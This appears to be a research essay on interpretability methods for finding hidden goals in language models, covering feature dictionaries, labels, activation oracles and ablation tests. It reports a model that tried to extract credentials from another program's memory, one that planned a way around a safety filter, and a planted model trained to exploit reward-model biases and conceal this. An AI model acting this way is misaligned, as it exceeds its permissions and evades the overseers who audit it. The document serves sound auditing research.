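The most stable design is also the worst at rebuilding the activations, so an interpreter can justify choosing a design from either end of the table. With more training, the share of unstable features fell until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

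These results are milder than Paulo and Belrose's, possibly because the model and dictionaries were smaller. The unstable features also seem to matter less. Their labels mostly describe spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, the unstable features cover much the same region of activation space across runs, but each run divides that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that this can happen even when the region contains real features, because the autoencoder cannot determine the right division.

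They also made dictionaries more stable by pooling the features from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that recurred most often and training the result briefly. The new dictionary explained almost as much variance and had far fewer unstable features. Other groups have tried tying features to examples from the training data, or training on text the model wrote, reasoning that outside text may be partly out of distribution for it. Such methods reduce the interpreter's freedom to pick a favorable seed, but they don't guarantee that the surviving features are the right ones, because the same mistake can appear in every run.

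### Features that split and merge

Size is harder to deal with, because pooling dictionaries of one size doesn't show which features another size would have produced. Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, by adding features from larger ones to smaller ones. Many features improved the reconstruction, which meant they added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while many others made it worse because they repeated information already there. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smallest.

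Even where features correspond across dictionaries, one may have split into several. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split in a larger dictionary into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Features can also merge. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two. A larger one has room for all nine combinations and can represent the blue square with one feature. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the single feature, even though "blue square" is the less basic concept. To take such compounds apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, fame, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital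 E.

Dictionary size could easily affect a claim about a model's goals. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for pleasing people and another for false statements. A larger one might merge them into "telling people what they want to hear", which sounds much more like an unwanted goal, even though the network hasn't changed.

Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and suggest trying several to see which suits the task best. That is sensible when the task has a known answer, such as removing a particular topic from a model's output. But an interpreter looking for an unknown goal can't tell which size suits the task best, and she may choose the one whose features look most like what she expected.

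### Dictionaries from untrained networks

An untrained network has not learned any goals. If a method finds similar things in untrained and trained networks, the findings probably come from the text or the architecture rather than from anything the trained network learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model label a sample of features and measured how well the labels predicted where the features were active. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models. Scores fell to near chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a fresh set of random numbers, so the measure is still somewhat informative.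 They suggest that random networks score well because language is already sparse, in that any given word or topic is rare, and a random network preserves or even amplifies this structure.

They did find one difference. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, whereas those in random networks mostly responded to one or a few. Gerasimov and colleagues found that when they trained dictionaries with different seeds, a large share of features recurred for the real GPT-2 but very few did for a random copy, even though the labels for the random copy's features could still score highly.

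Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the real network and made part of the dictionary random. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. One of the three partly random versions is less random than it sounds, because it lets each direction move up to 37 degrees from its starting point. Still, the scores are so close that a high score doesn't show that a dictionary has found what the network uses.

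### The test against randomised weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this kind of comparison into a statistical test. It begins with its own example of an artefact. A probe could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a Google language model, even though the model's weights were completely random.

1. Choose a method and a score for its result, such as a probe's accuracy on unseen reviews.
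2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score.
3. Give the same architecture random weights, repeat the whole procedure, including the training of a new probe, and record that score too.
4. Do this for B random networks in all.
5. Calculate p = (1 + m) / (B + 1), where m is the number of random networks that scored at least as well as the trained one.

Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test, run with 20 random networks, could not distinguish them from probes on those networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. A third experiment examined whether a Pythia model represents where places are, and its results passed in the final layers. The test can therefore reject a finding that looked strong compared with guessing and still accept others.

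With only twenty random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, and it rises to 0.095 if even one of them matches the trained network. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, and an interpreter who tested them all and applied Bonferroni's correction would need at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass. She could instead treat the search as part of the method and compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network.

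She also has to decide what to randomise. In the experiment on places, the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the numbers that stand for each word as it enters the network) and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings already held some information about location, so this tested whether the later layers added to it. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether the model had learned anything about location, which is a much easier test to pass.

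A finding that passes the comparison with random weights depends at least partly on training, but the network may not use it, and other explanations may fit the same activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls eliminating artefacts that also appear in random networks "a very low bar". The bar is especially low for goals, because any model that has learned to predict crime novels will probably represent deception better than random weights do, even if the model itself is honest. A trained network known to lack the goal would be a better comparison, but an interpreter seldom has one unless someone planted the goal deliberately.

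### Sixty-five features about deception

Suppose an interpreter suspects that a model is deceiving its users. She trains a dictionary of 65,536 features, has them all labelled and searches the labels for deception. If one label in a thousand mentions it, she will find about 65 features, including some for poker, tax fraud and probably camouflaged insects. She would find about as many in an honest model trained on the same text, so finding them doesn't change the odds that the model has a deceptive goal.

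An interpreter who finds 65 deception features in one dictionary might narrow them down by checking which are active in a conversation that worries her. But if each has a 5% chance of being active there for an unrelated reason, about three will be, and the chance of at least one is 96% if they are independent. She could also search a second dictionary trained with a different seed. If deception features are shared between seeds at the rate Paulo and Belrose found in Llama 3 8B, it will contain about 20 of the original 65 and 45 new ones. With one dictionary for each of that model's 32 layers, she would have about 2,100 features to choose from.

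To use one of these features as evidence, she should pick it on one set of conversations, report how many features she searched, and test it on another set. A feature is a better candidate if it reappears in dictionaries trained with other seeds and sizes, though the poker feature might reappear too.

She then needs to separate deception as a topic from deception by the model. An accurate summary of a fraud trial discusses deception at length, but the model isn't deceiving anyone by writing it. A false report that all the tests passed may not mention deception at all. If a feature is active on the summary but not on the report, it tracks the topic. The reverse pattern is much better evidence that the feature tracks deception by the model, and the evidence is stronger still if changing the feature makes the model more honest. Checking that takes a causal test, which requires her to make further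 choices.

Even then she has found a behaviour rather than a goal, because deception is usually a means to something else. The model might be lying to please the user, to avoid being shut down or to follow its instructions. She can test these explanations with pairs of situations. If the model lies to avoid shutdown, the feature should be active when the truth would get it shut down and inactive when it wouldn't, even if the lie would please the user equally in both. She should write down what she expects before she looks at the activations.

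## Naming what was found: labels and the interpreter's expectations

The interpreter who found 65 deception features in her dictionary of 65,536 did so by searching labels that a language model had written, without reading through the dictionary itself. A label describes a pattern of numbers in words that can support a claim, and her expectations can easily influence the labeling.

### How a feature gets its label

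Most labelling follows a routine that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for single neurons in 2023. A researcher or a language model reads short passages around a feature's strongest activations and proposes a phrase for what the passages have in common.

The researcher then scores the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes three ways to do this.

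- In simulation, a language model reads the label and guesses how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.
- In detection, the model reads a window of text and judges whether anything in it fits the label.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in the window carry marks, and the model judges whether those tokens fit.

Detection and fuzzing use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of active windows that the model accepts and the share of inactive windows that it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5.

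Suppose a feature is most active on flattery and weakly active on any polite sentence. A labeller who sees only the strongest examples will write "flattery", while one who sees a sample from the whole range may write "politeness". Only "flattery" sounds like a clue to an unwanted goal. The researcher also chooses the text, the window length, and the models that write and score the labels. Chen cites work by van der Ben and colleagues in which the choice of text and the sampling of examples affected scores more than the dictionary's design did.

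### A neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed early on, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend heavily on the text used to study it. They picked single neurons in BERT's last layer and read the sentences that activated each one most. Neuron 221 appeared to have one meaning on 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, another on a second dataset, and a third on BookCorpus, a collection of books. According to a survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons in the BERT study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. A researcher who used only one dataset would have had a convincing label and no reason to doubt it.

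One remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next word, and drew its examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two of these datasets, so a pattern they share is more meaningful. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

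This is especially awkward for goals, because a claim about a goal covers situations that nobody has observed yet. An interpreter who labels a feature from web text and then relies on that label while the model works as a coding agent is applying it to a different dataset from the one she used to choose it.

### High scores without reading the label

A good score is supposed to guard against bad labels. Chen tested how much of a score a simple rule could get without reading the label.

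Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores fuzzing results for a GPT-2 dictionary. Chen randomly sampled 500 of its features, with 1,001 scoring runs by language models. The windows are 17 tokens long and centred on the feature's strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of the active windows. In the inactive windows, the marks almost never fall there. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked therefore reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without reading the label, and a rule that only counts the marks reaches 0.969. The language models, which did read the labels, reached 0.838.

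Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version was used. If the marks in inactive windows were instead placed at random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead would no longer be statistically clear. The counting rule doesn't depend on the inferred version.

OpenAI's simulation data allow a different shortcut because they list each neuron's five most activating passages first. A rule that predicts activity only in those five passages gets a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 working from the labels. Chen found this rule after looking at the data.

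The language models may not have used these shortcuts. On the few items where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer (16 per scorer), they rarely followed it. Chen also ran a preregistered test on 49 features with Jev, a commercial model. The test compared Jev's simulation scores on the stored windows with its scores on windows cut at random offsets from ordinary web text. The average fell from 0.478 on the stored windows to 0.331 on web text, but the features stayed in roughly the same order (rank correlation 0.732). Shuffling the labels among the features lowered the score on web text to 0.013, so the labels do carry information. But a score means little without knowing what a rule that ignores the label would get on the same items.

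Choosing between rival labels is harder. The 49 features had 105 labels in total, and Chen had Jev pick the best one for each feature. When Chen split the windows in half, the best label differed between the halves for 25% of features on one set of text and 31% on the other. With so few windows per feature, the score often didn't show which label was better, so an interpreter would be free to prefer the one she expected.

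### Feature 30277

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) labelled a feature while knowing exactly what goal they were looking for. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to rebuild a model that Anthropic researchers had made for a blind auditing game. The model's planted goal is to please reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training.

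They planted it in three stages. First they trained Llama on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Next they trained it to favour answers that exploited the biases, holding out five as a test. Finally they trained it to conceal all this when questioned, after which automated questioning almost never got the model to reveal it.

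To look inside the model, the researchers used an existing feature dictionary for ordinary Llama, which had not been trained on the invented documents. They ran the model on every prompt in the second-stage training set, added up each feature's activity on the token that marks the assistant's turn, and examined the 20 most active features. From these they singled out Feature 30277.

Considerable evidence supports their reading. The feature is active where the model puts a country's population in brackets, writes a needless decimal place, recommends a film, urges the user to vote or turns a contrast into a list. These behaviours have little in common except that the invented documents describe them all as things reward models like. The feature is also active on the documents themselves, where they describe the biases and where they mention the fictitious Oxford study that supposedly found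 them. The team selected the 20 candidates by activity, not by searching labels for the word "reward".

The researchers knew the planted goal when they chose among the 20 features, and one in 20 could easily seem to fit it by accident. But a feature that is active on five unrelated quirks and on the documents is hard to attribute to chance. Deciding what to call the feature is harder than ruling out an accidental match.

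In the original Llama, the feature is active mainly on chemistry terms and discussions of technology, and sometimes on text about machine learning. A reader who had only those examples would probably have called it "technical vocabulary". If she had also seen the transcripts, she might have tried "needless detail", which fits the populations and decimals but not the films, or "habits added by fine-tuning". Sheshadri and colleagues describe it in their introduction as "related to reinforcement learning", which fits the planted goal much better than it fits most of the text that activated the feature in the original model.

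To help choose between these names, someone could train another copy of Llama as a control, giving it the same quirks without ever telling it about reward models. If Feature 30277 were just as active in that copy, "habits added by fine-tuning" would be the better label. Sheshadri and colleagues present their analysis as a brief study. Their most important caveat is that they ran no auditing game, so they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped a team discover the goal.

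### Describing an activation in sentences

Some newer tools skip the dictionary and describe an activation directly in prose. One kind is the activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built them for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned on about a million examples.

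The interpreter writes the question, so she supplies some of the words in the answer. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment". In one version, they forced the next word to be one of those two. They swapped the order of the options to cancel any bias towards the one mentioned last, and read activations at three depths. These precautions are sensible, but the forced choice left the oracle no way to say that the model had no belief about it.

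Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewording of a question moved their own oracles' scores by about ten percentage points either way. Their main tool takes no question. It consists of two copies of the model under study: a verbalizer, which turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. Training adjusts both to make the average of this error small:

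‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from the text. The hope is that if the reconstructor can rebuild the original activation from a text, the text must describe what was in that activation.

Expectations still influence the verbalizer through its initial training. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so the team first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and wrote down what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The team acknowledges that the prompt for these summaries "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

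### Whose knowledge is in the answer

A description of an activation could come from the activation or from what the describer already knows. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. They compared two methods of describing activations against the same language model given only the original text and the question.

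| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Describer trained on activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Describer without such training | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The activations added nothing on average. Li and colleagues also rebuilt the input text from the activations and answered the questions from that text, which worked about as well as the trained describer on most tasks. A describer could therefore succeed by working out what the model had read and then answering from the describer's own knowledge. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the describer facts that the model under study lacked, and the describer often answered with those facts anyway.

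These tests concern facts rather than goals, but the same thing could happen with motives. A language model was trained on many stories in which machines scheme. If it can tell from an activation that an AI agent is searching for a password, it could supply a motive from those stories. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) cites the reconstruction of surrounding text as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

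Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence that their descriptions sometimes come from the activations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and the descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the reply, although nobody had asked about languages. The team looked for the cause and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

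The same descriptions also contain many false statements. When the team checked claims about the input text, broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The team could check these claims against the text, but no comparable check exists for claims about the model's goals.

How well an account rebuilds an activation is a weak test of whether the account is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested true accounts of activations from 40 conversations. They scored better than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent versions of themselves with one, two or four claims falsified, they scored better in only 56–64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The falsified accounts were also as good as the true ones at picking out the right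 activation from the 40. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) distinguishes identifying from explaining in its title. If an account correctly describes a model searching for a file but gives the wrong reason, the score may barely change, even though a claim about the model's goal depends on that reason.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, try to fix the training signal. Two explanations can fit different ranges of activations that have the same average, and a reward for reconstructing one activation gives both the same score. Their method scores the whole range, which slowed the growth of false claims in three families of models.

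Oracles also give no sign of how certain they are, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, even when the activations contain them. If an oracle never mentions deception, that is therefore weak evidence that the model is honest.

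The describer's own knowledge matters most when the describer starts as a copy of the model with the planted goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their tool to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same goal as the Llama model. Its descriptions mentioned reward models, and sometimes the Oxford study, even for a prompt about an omelette. The describer, which they call the verbalizer, had started as a copy of that model, so its weights already contained the invented research.

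The difference between layers suggests that the tool was not simply repeating its prior knowledge. A tool trained on activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while one trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. If both started with the same knowledge, the difference presumably came from the activations. But an interpreter who had used only the later layer, the depth the team chose for its three main models, might have concluded that the model had an odd preference for chocolate.

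### From a topic to a want

If a feature or a description does concern reward models, there are several ways to say so, each a stronger claim than the one before. The right-hand column gives an observation that would count against each wording.

| Wording | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| "Text about reward models" | The feature is inactive on new documents about reward models |
| "This answer exploits a known bias" | It is just as active on the same quirks in a model that never learned about reward models |
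| "The model expects a high reward" | It stays active after the model learns that reward models now dislike the quirk |
| "The model wants a high reward" | The model learns this and keeps the quirk anyway |

Label scores cannot justify choosing one of the four wordings over another. A scorer reads text and uses the label to judge where the feature is active, and on the original transcripts all four wordings might pick out nearly the same tokens. An interpreter could therefore move from the first wording to the last without lowering the score.

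Sheshadri and colleagues tested the last wording behaviourally. They showed their model news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, and attributed the preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. A model that wants high reward should follow the preference more often when it belongs to a reward model. Llama followed it only slightly more often in that case, with largely overlapping confidence intervals, whereas for the original Haiku model the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. Llama did exploit the five biases held out of its second stage, which supports a general tendency, although it had read about those five in the documents. So even here, where the researchers planted the goal, "wants high reward" goes somewhat beyond the evidence, and a label on Feature 30277 can't supply the evidence that is missing.

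Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a line of code in its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. It nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of an activation and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the network. Odd answers became much more common. This supports the view that the model was using information about reward, rather than just registering the topic. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

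### A system card that names motives

Developers now use such labels when they assess new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes oracles and features as practical tools in its alignment assessment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) uses them to explain why early versions of the model misbehaved.

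Anthropic began with a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It found features for them and flagged any training transcript on which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Using more features flags more ordinary transcripts by chance. Anthropic then removed groups in which the model was merely reading or writing fiction about the concept, and staff reviewed the most worrying of the rest. These steps partly address the problem of features that respond to a concept as a topic. But a search that starts from worrying concepts can produce only worrying labels, and a feature for diligence might have been just as active on the same transcripts.

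In one flagged episode, the model was supposed to delete some files but emptied them instead because a bug had left it without a deletion tool. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it planned this. Anthropic then refers to an implied restriction "which the model internally represents as morally wrong". This wording attributes a moral judgement to the model, although the feature's label describes only what a set of example texts have in common. The feature might equally respond to actions that people tend to regret, whether or not the model judges them to be wrong.

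In another episode, the model lacked the credentials to sign some code, and the user objected, "But you did it before!" The model searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. During this search, features for persisting after failure, falling back on another method and changing approach were active, and so was a feature that responds to phrases like "jackpot". Anthropic describes these as "features reflecting its drive to accomplish goals", and speculates that the model's "desire to accomplish the user's goals" outweighed its assessment of the risk.

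None of those labels mentions a drive or a desire. The model kept failing and trying something else, and features for failing and trying something else were active, as we would expect whatever its goal was. "Desire to accomplish the user's goals" also implies that the model should stop if the user says the signature no longer matters. Anthropic marks the sentence about desire as speculation, but not the phrase about drive.

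Elsewhere the wording is more careful. Anthropic says that neither the features nor the descriptions clearly show that the model knew its actions were wrong in the credential search. In a third episode, the model planned a way around a safety filter, and features for secrecy and policy violation were active although the text mentioned neither, which is better evidence than a feature responding to words on the page. However, the descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate, and Anthropic concludes that the features track the circumvention, not a belief that circumvention is wrong. An interpreter could easily have reported that the model believed it was doing wrong, or that it did not, depending on whether they had only the features or only the descriptions.

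Anthropic also tested the label "unsafe and risky code" by changing the feature's strength during the credential search. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse and search less, although the label might lead one to expect more unsafe behaviour. Weakening it also reduced the search, because the model then used ordinary means to do the task. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative connotation, which dominates when the feature is strong. That may be right, since a moderate increase did produce more misbehaviour in some other settings. But until someone specifies the strength at which the connotation dominates, the explanation is compatible with strengthening the feature producing either more misbehaviour or less.

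## Choosing the causal test: ablation baseline and success metric

Anthropic ran a causal test when it strengthened and weakened the "unsafe and risky code" feature. An interpreter who runs such a test by ablation has to choose a baseline and a success metric, and the same component can look essential or irrelevant depending on those choices.

Most of the measurements below come from small tasks with a known right answer, such as completing a sentence with the correct name. They are direct evidence about the methods but only indirect evidence about goals.

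### What to put in a component's place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common ablation baselines, which measure different things, and proposes a new one.

| Ablation | What replaces the activation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What does the model do if the component contributes nothing at all? |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of prompts | What does this prompt's departure from the average contribute? |
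| Resample | Its value on another prompt, drawn at random | What happens if the component responds to the wrong prompt? |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt that lacks the thing under study | What does the difference between the two prompts contribute? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well could the rest of the model do without the component? |

The names vary, and some researchers call the counterfactual version resampling too. The optimal constant is

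a* = argminₐ E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the model's usual output on a prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component's activation fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. E is the average over prompts.

The argument for this baseline is that replacing a value can do two kinds of damage. It deletes the information the old value carried about the prompt, and it can also disrupt the later layers, either by making the model treat the prompt as a different one or by creating a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this second kind spoofing. Zero, mean, random resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, because none of their replacement values depends on the prompt. Any damage beyond what the optimal constant causes must therefore come from spoofing.

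They measured the damage in GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. This suggests that most of the damage measured with the other three methods comes from the replacement values, not from losing the component.

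Optimal ablation gives the smallest figure by definition, so the figure's size alone doesn't show that it is the right one. A better argument is that optimal ablation ranks components much as counterfactual ablation does. The rank correlation is 0.91, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

Counterfactual ablation is hard to apply to goals because it needs a prompt that differs from the original only in the feature being studied. In a sentence about Mary and John, the researcher can swap in other names, but it is much less clear how to give a coding agent the same job with nothing to gain from deceiving anyone. Li and Janson call constructing such prompts subjective even for simple tasks.

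### One unit under three baselines

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, one of which serves the goal that the interpreter suspects. A unit inside the agent has activation a, and the score for the goal-directed action is

s = 0.6a − 1

The score s is the logit of the goal-directed action minus the logit of the other action, where a logit is the number the network computes for an action before converting it to a probability. The probability of the goal-directed action is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so the agent prefers that action when s is positive. The unit's activation is 5 on the prompt in question, 4 on average, and 1 on a contrasting prompt where the goal is not at stake.

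| Baseline | Activation | Score | Probability of goal-directed action | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 5 | 2.0 | 88% | Goal-directed |
| Mean | 4 | 1.4 | 80% | Goal-directed |
| Resample from the contrasting prompt | 1 | −0.4 | 40% | The other one |
| Zero | 0 | −1.0 | 27% | The other one |

The unit looks decisive on any metric under zero ablation or resampling. Under mean ablation, the result depends on the metric. The score falls by 30% and the probability by eight points, but the agent's choice stays the same. An interpreter could truthfully report either that removing the unit reduced the goal-directed action's lead by almost a third or that it did not change what the agent did.

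None of these results is a mistake. The unit's activation is five, and its average across prompts is four, so mean ablation lowers it by only one.

Suppose the activation is 5 on three-quarters of prompts and 1 on the rest, so the average is 4. Random resampling then leaves the score at 2.0 in three-quarters of runs and cuts it to −0.4 in the rest. The average score is 1.4, the same as under mean ablation, but the agent now changes its choice in a quarter of runs. If L were the squared difference in score, optimal ablation would coincide with mean ablation here, because the score is a straight line in a. In a real network the later layers are not linear, and the two can differ considerably.

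The metric can also hide a large effect. If other units add 3 to the score, zero ablation still lowers the score by 3 points, but from 5 to 2. The probability falls only from 99% to 88%, and the agent makes the same choice under every baseline.

### Corrupting a prompt and repairing it

Researchers often test a component by restoring its activation instead of ablating it. In activation patching, they run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, such as one about the Colosseum, and repeat that run with one component's activation restored from the clean run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component matters for the answer.

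In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) made what they believed was the first systematic study of how the details of activation patching affect its results. They corrupted prompts in two ways, by adding random noise to the key words and by replacing those words with similar ones. Earlier work with noise had located the recall of facts in the early-middle layers of GPT-2 XL. With replacement words, the peak effect of patching those layers was between a fifth and a half as large as with noise.

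Noise seems to do more than remove information. In the name-completion task, certain attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers added noise, the heads put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. With a replacement word, the heads attended to a single name as usual. The researchers also missed most of the heads that copy the answer when they corrupted the repeated name, but found all three with almost every technique when they corrupted the other mentions.

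The metric determined whether the test detected a head that pushes the model away from the correct name. After corruption, the correct name had a probability of only 3%, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most three percentage points. Detection by probability required a drop of 2.7 points, and this head produced a drop of 2.2. The logit difference has no such lower limit, and the test detected the head when it used that metric.

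An interpreter who studies rare misbehaviour would face the same floor. If a model takes a harmful action 1% of the time, removing the component that promotes the action can lower its probability by one percentage point at most, however important the component is. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement words and logit differences, which would help here.

### A circuit that scores over 100%

Later work has made the problem look larger. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines the score for a whole circuit, which researchers calculate by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the full model's logit difference survives. The score originally reported for GPT-2's name-completion circuit was 87%.

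Miller and colleagues list six choices behind such a figure. The researcher decides how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, which value to insert, and at which positions in the text to insert it. The other two choices are whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. In seven earlier studies, no two teams had made the same six choices.

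When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of components, the score rose substantially. When they also ablated only at the text positions the original team had specified, the median score was well over 100%, even though this version best represents that team's claim. Ablating at every position lowered the score, and resampling tended to give lower scores than mean ablation. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit scored the wrong name above the right one. Miller and colleagues think the original team would have been much less confident if it had seen such scores, and might have settled on a different circuit.

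The score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real circuit, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

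An informal note, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, gives another example of what averages hide. A sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for name completion across the whole dataset, but it was involved in only one of the two word orders. The note's author recommends reporting the variance along with the average, and thinks discarding examples until the variance is small would soon resemble fishing for a result.

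Li and Janson responded to this variety by looking for one best baseline. Miller and colleagues doubt that there is one. Their example is a tiny network that other researchers had compiled from a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection in it carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. This connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the information and breaks the program, but not under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed imperfect when researchers scored them against the zero-ablation circuit. All three scored perfectly once Miller and colleagues matched them to connections and used the resampling circuit instead.

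A goal that a model pursues all the time would resemble those positions. If the unit in the worked example had an activation of 5 on every prompt, its average would be 5 and so would any resampled value. Neither mean nor resample ablation would change anything, and the interpreter would conclude that the unit doesn't matter. Zero ablation could reveal the goal, but it would also reveal the components for grammar and everything else the model always does. Miller and colleagues consider mean and resample ablation more principled. These methods probably are better for isolating a narrow task, but they could miss a persistent goal.

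### Success through a dormant pathway

Many researchers believe a network represents a concept as a direction across many units, so they swap activations only along that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a swap can succeed for the wrong reason.

Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x and returns it. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is

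y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit is disconnected, since its value never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third contributes to the output.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 3 and swaps in the activations from 7, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units go from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), because the swap splits the first unit's difference of 4 equally between the first two units. The output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, just as if the input had been 7, although neither of the units that changed played any part in the original computation.

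Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. An automatic search produced a direction inside one block of layer 8 that seemed to record which name came first. Swapping the activation along this direction reduced the model's logit difference by 46.7% on average, but swapping the block's entire activation did not reduce it at all. When the team removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction the model really used should have kept most of its effect.

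The result also depends on the success metric. The swap that moved the logit difference by 46.7% made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first measure because, they argue, several components often contribute to the same behavior, and three effects of that size combined would change the answer.

The same search also found a good direction in the residual stream, the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer. Swapping activations along this direction changed the model's choice in 74.8% of cases, and still did in 63.1% with the direction's disconnected part removed.

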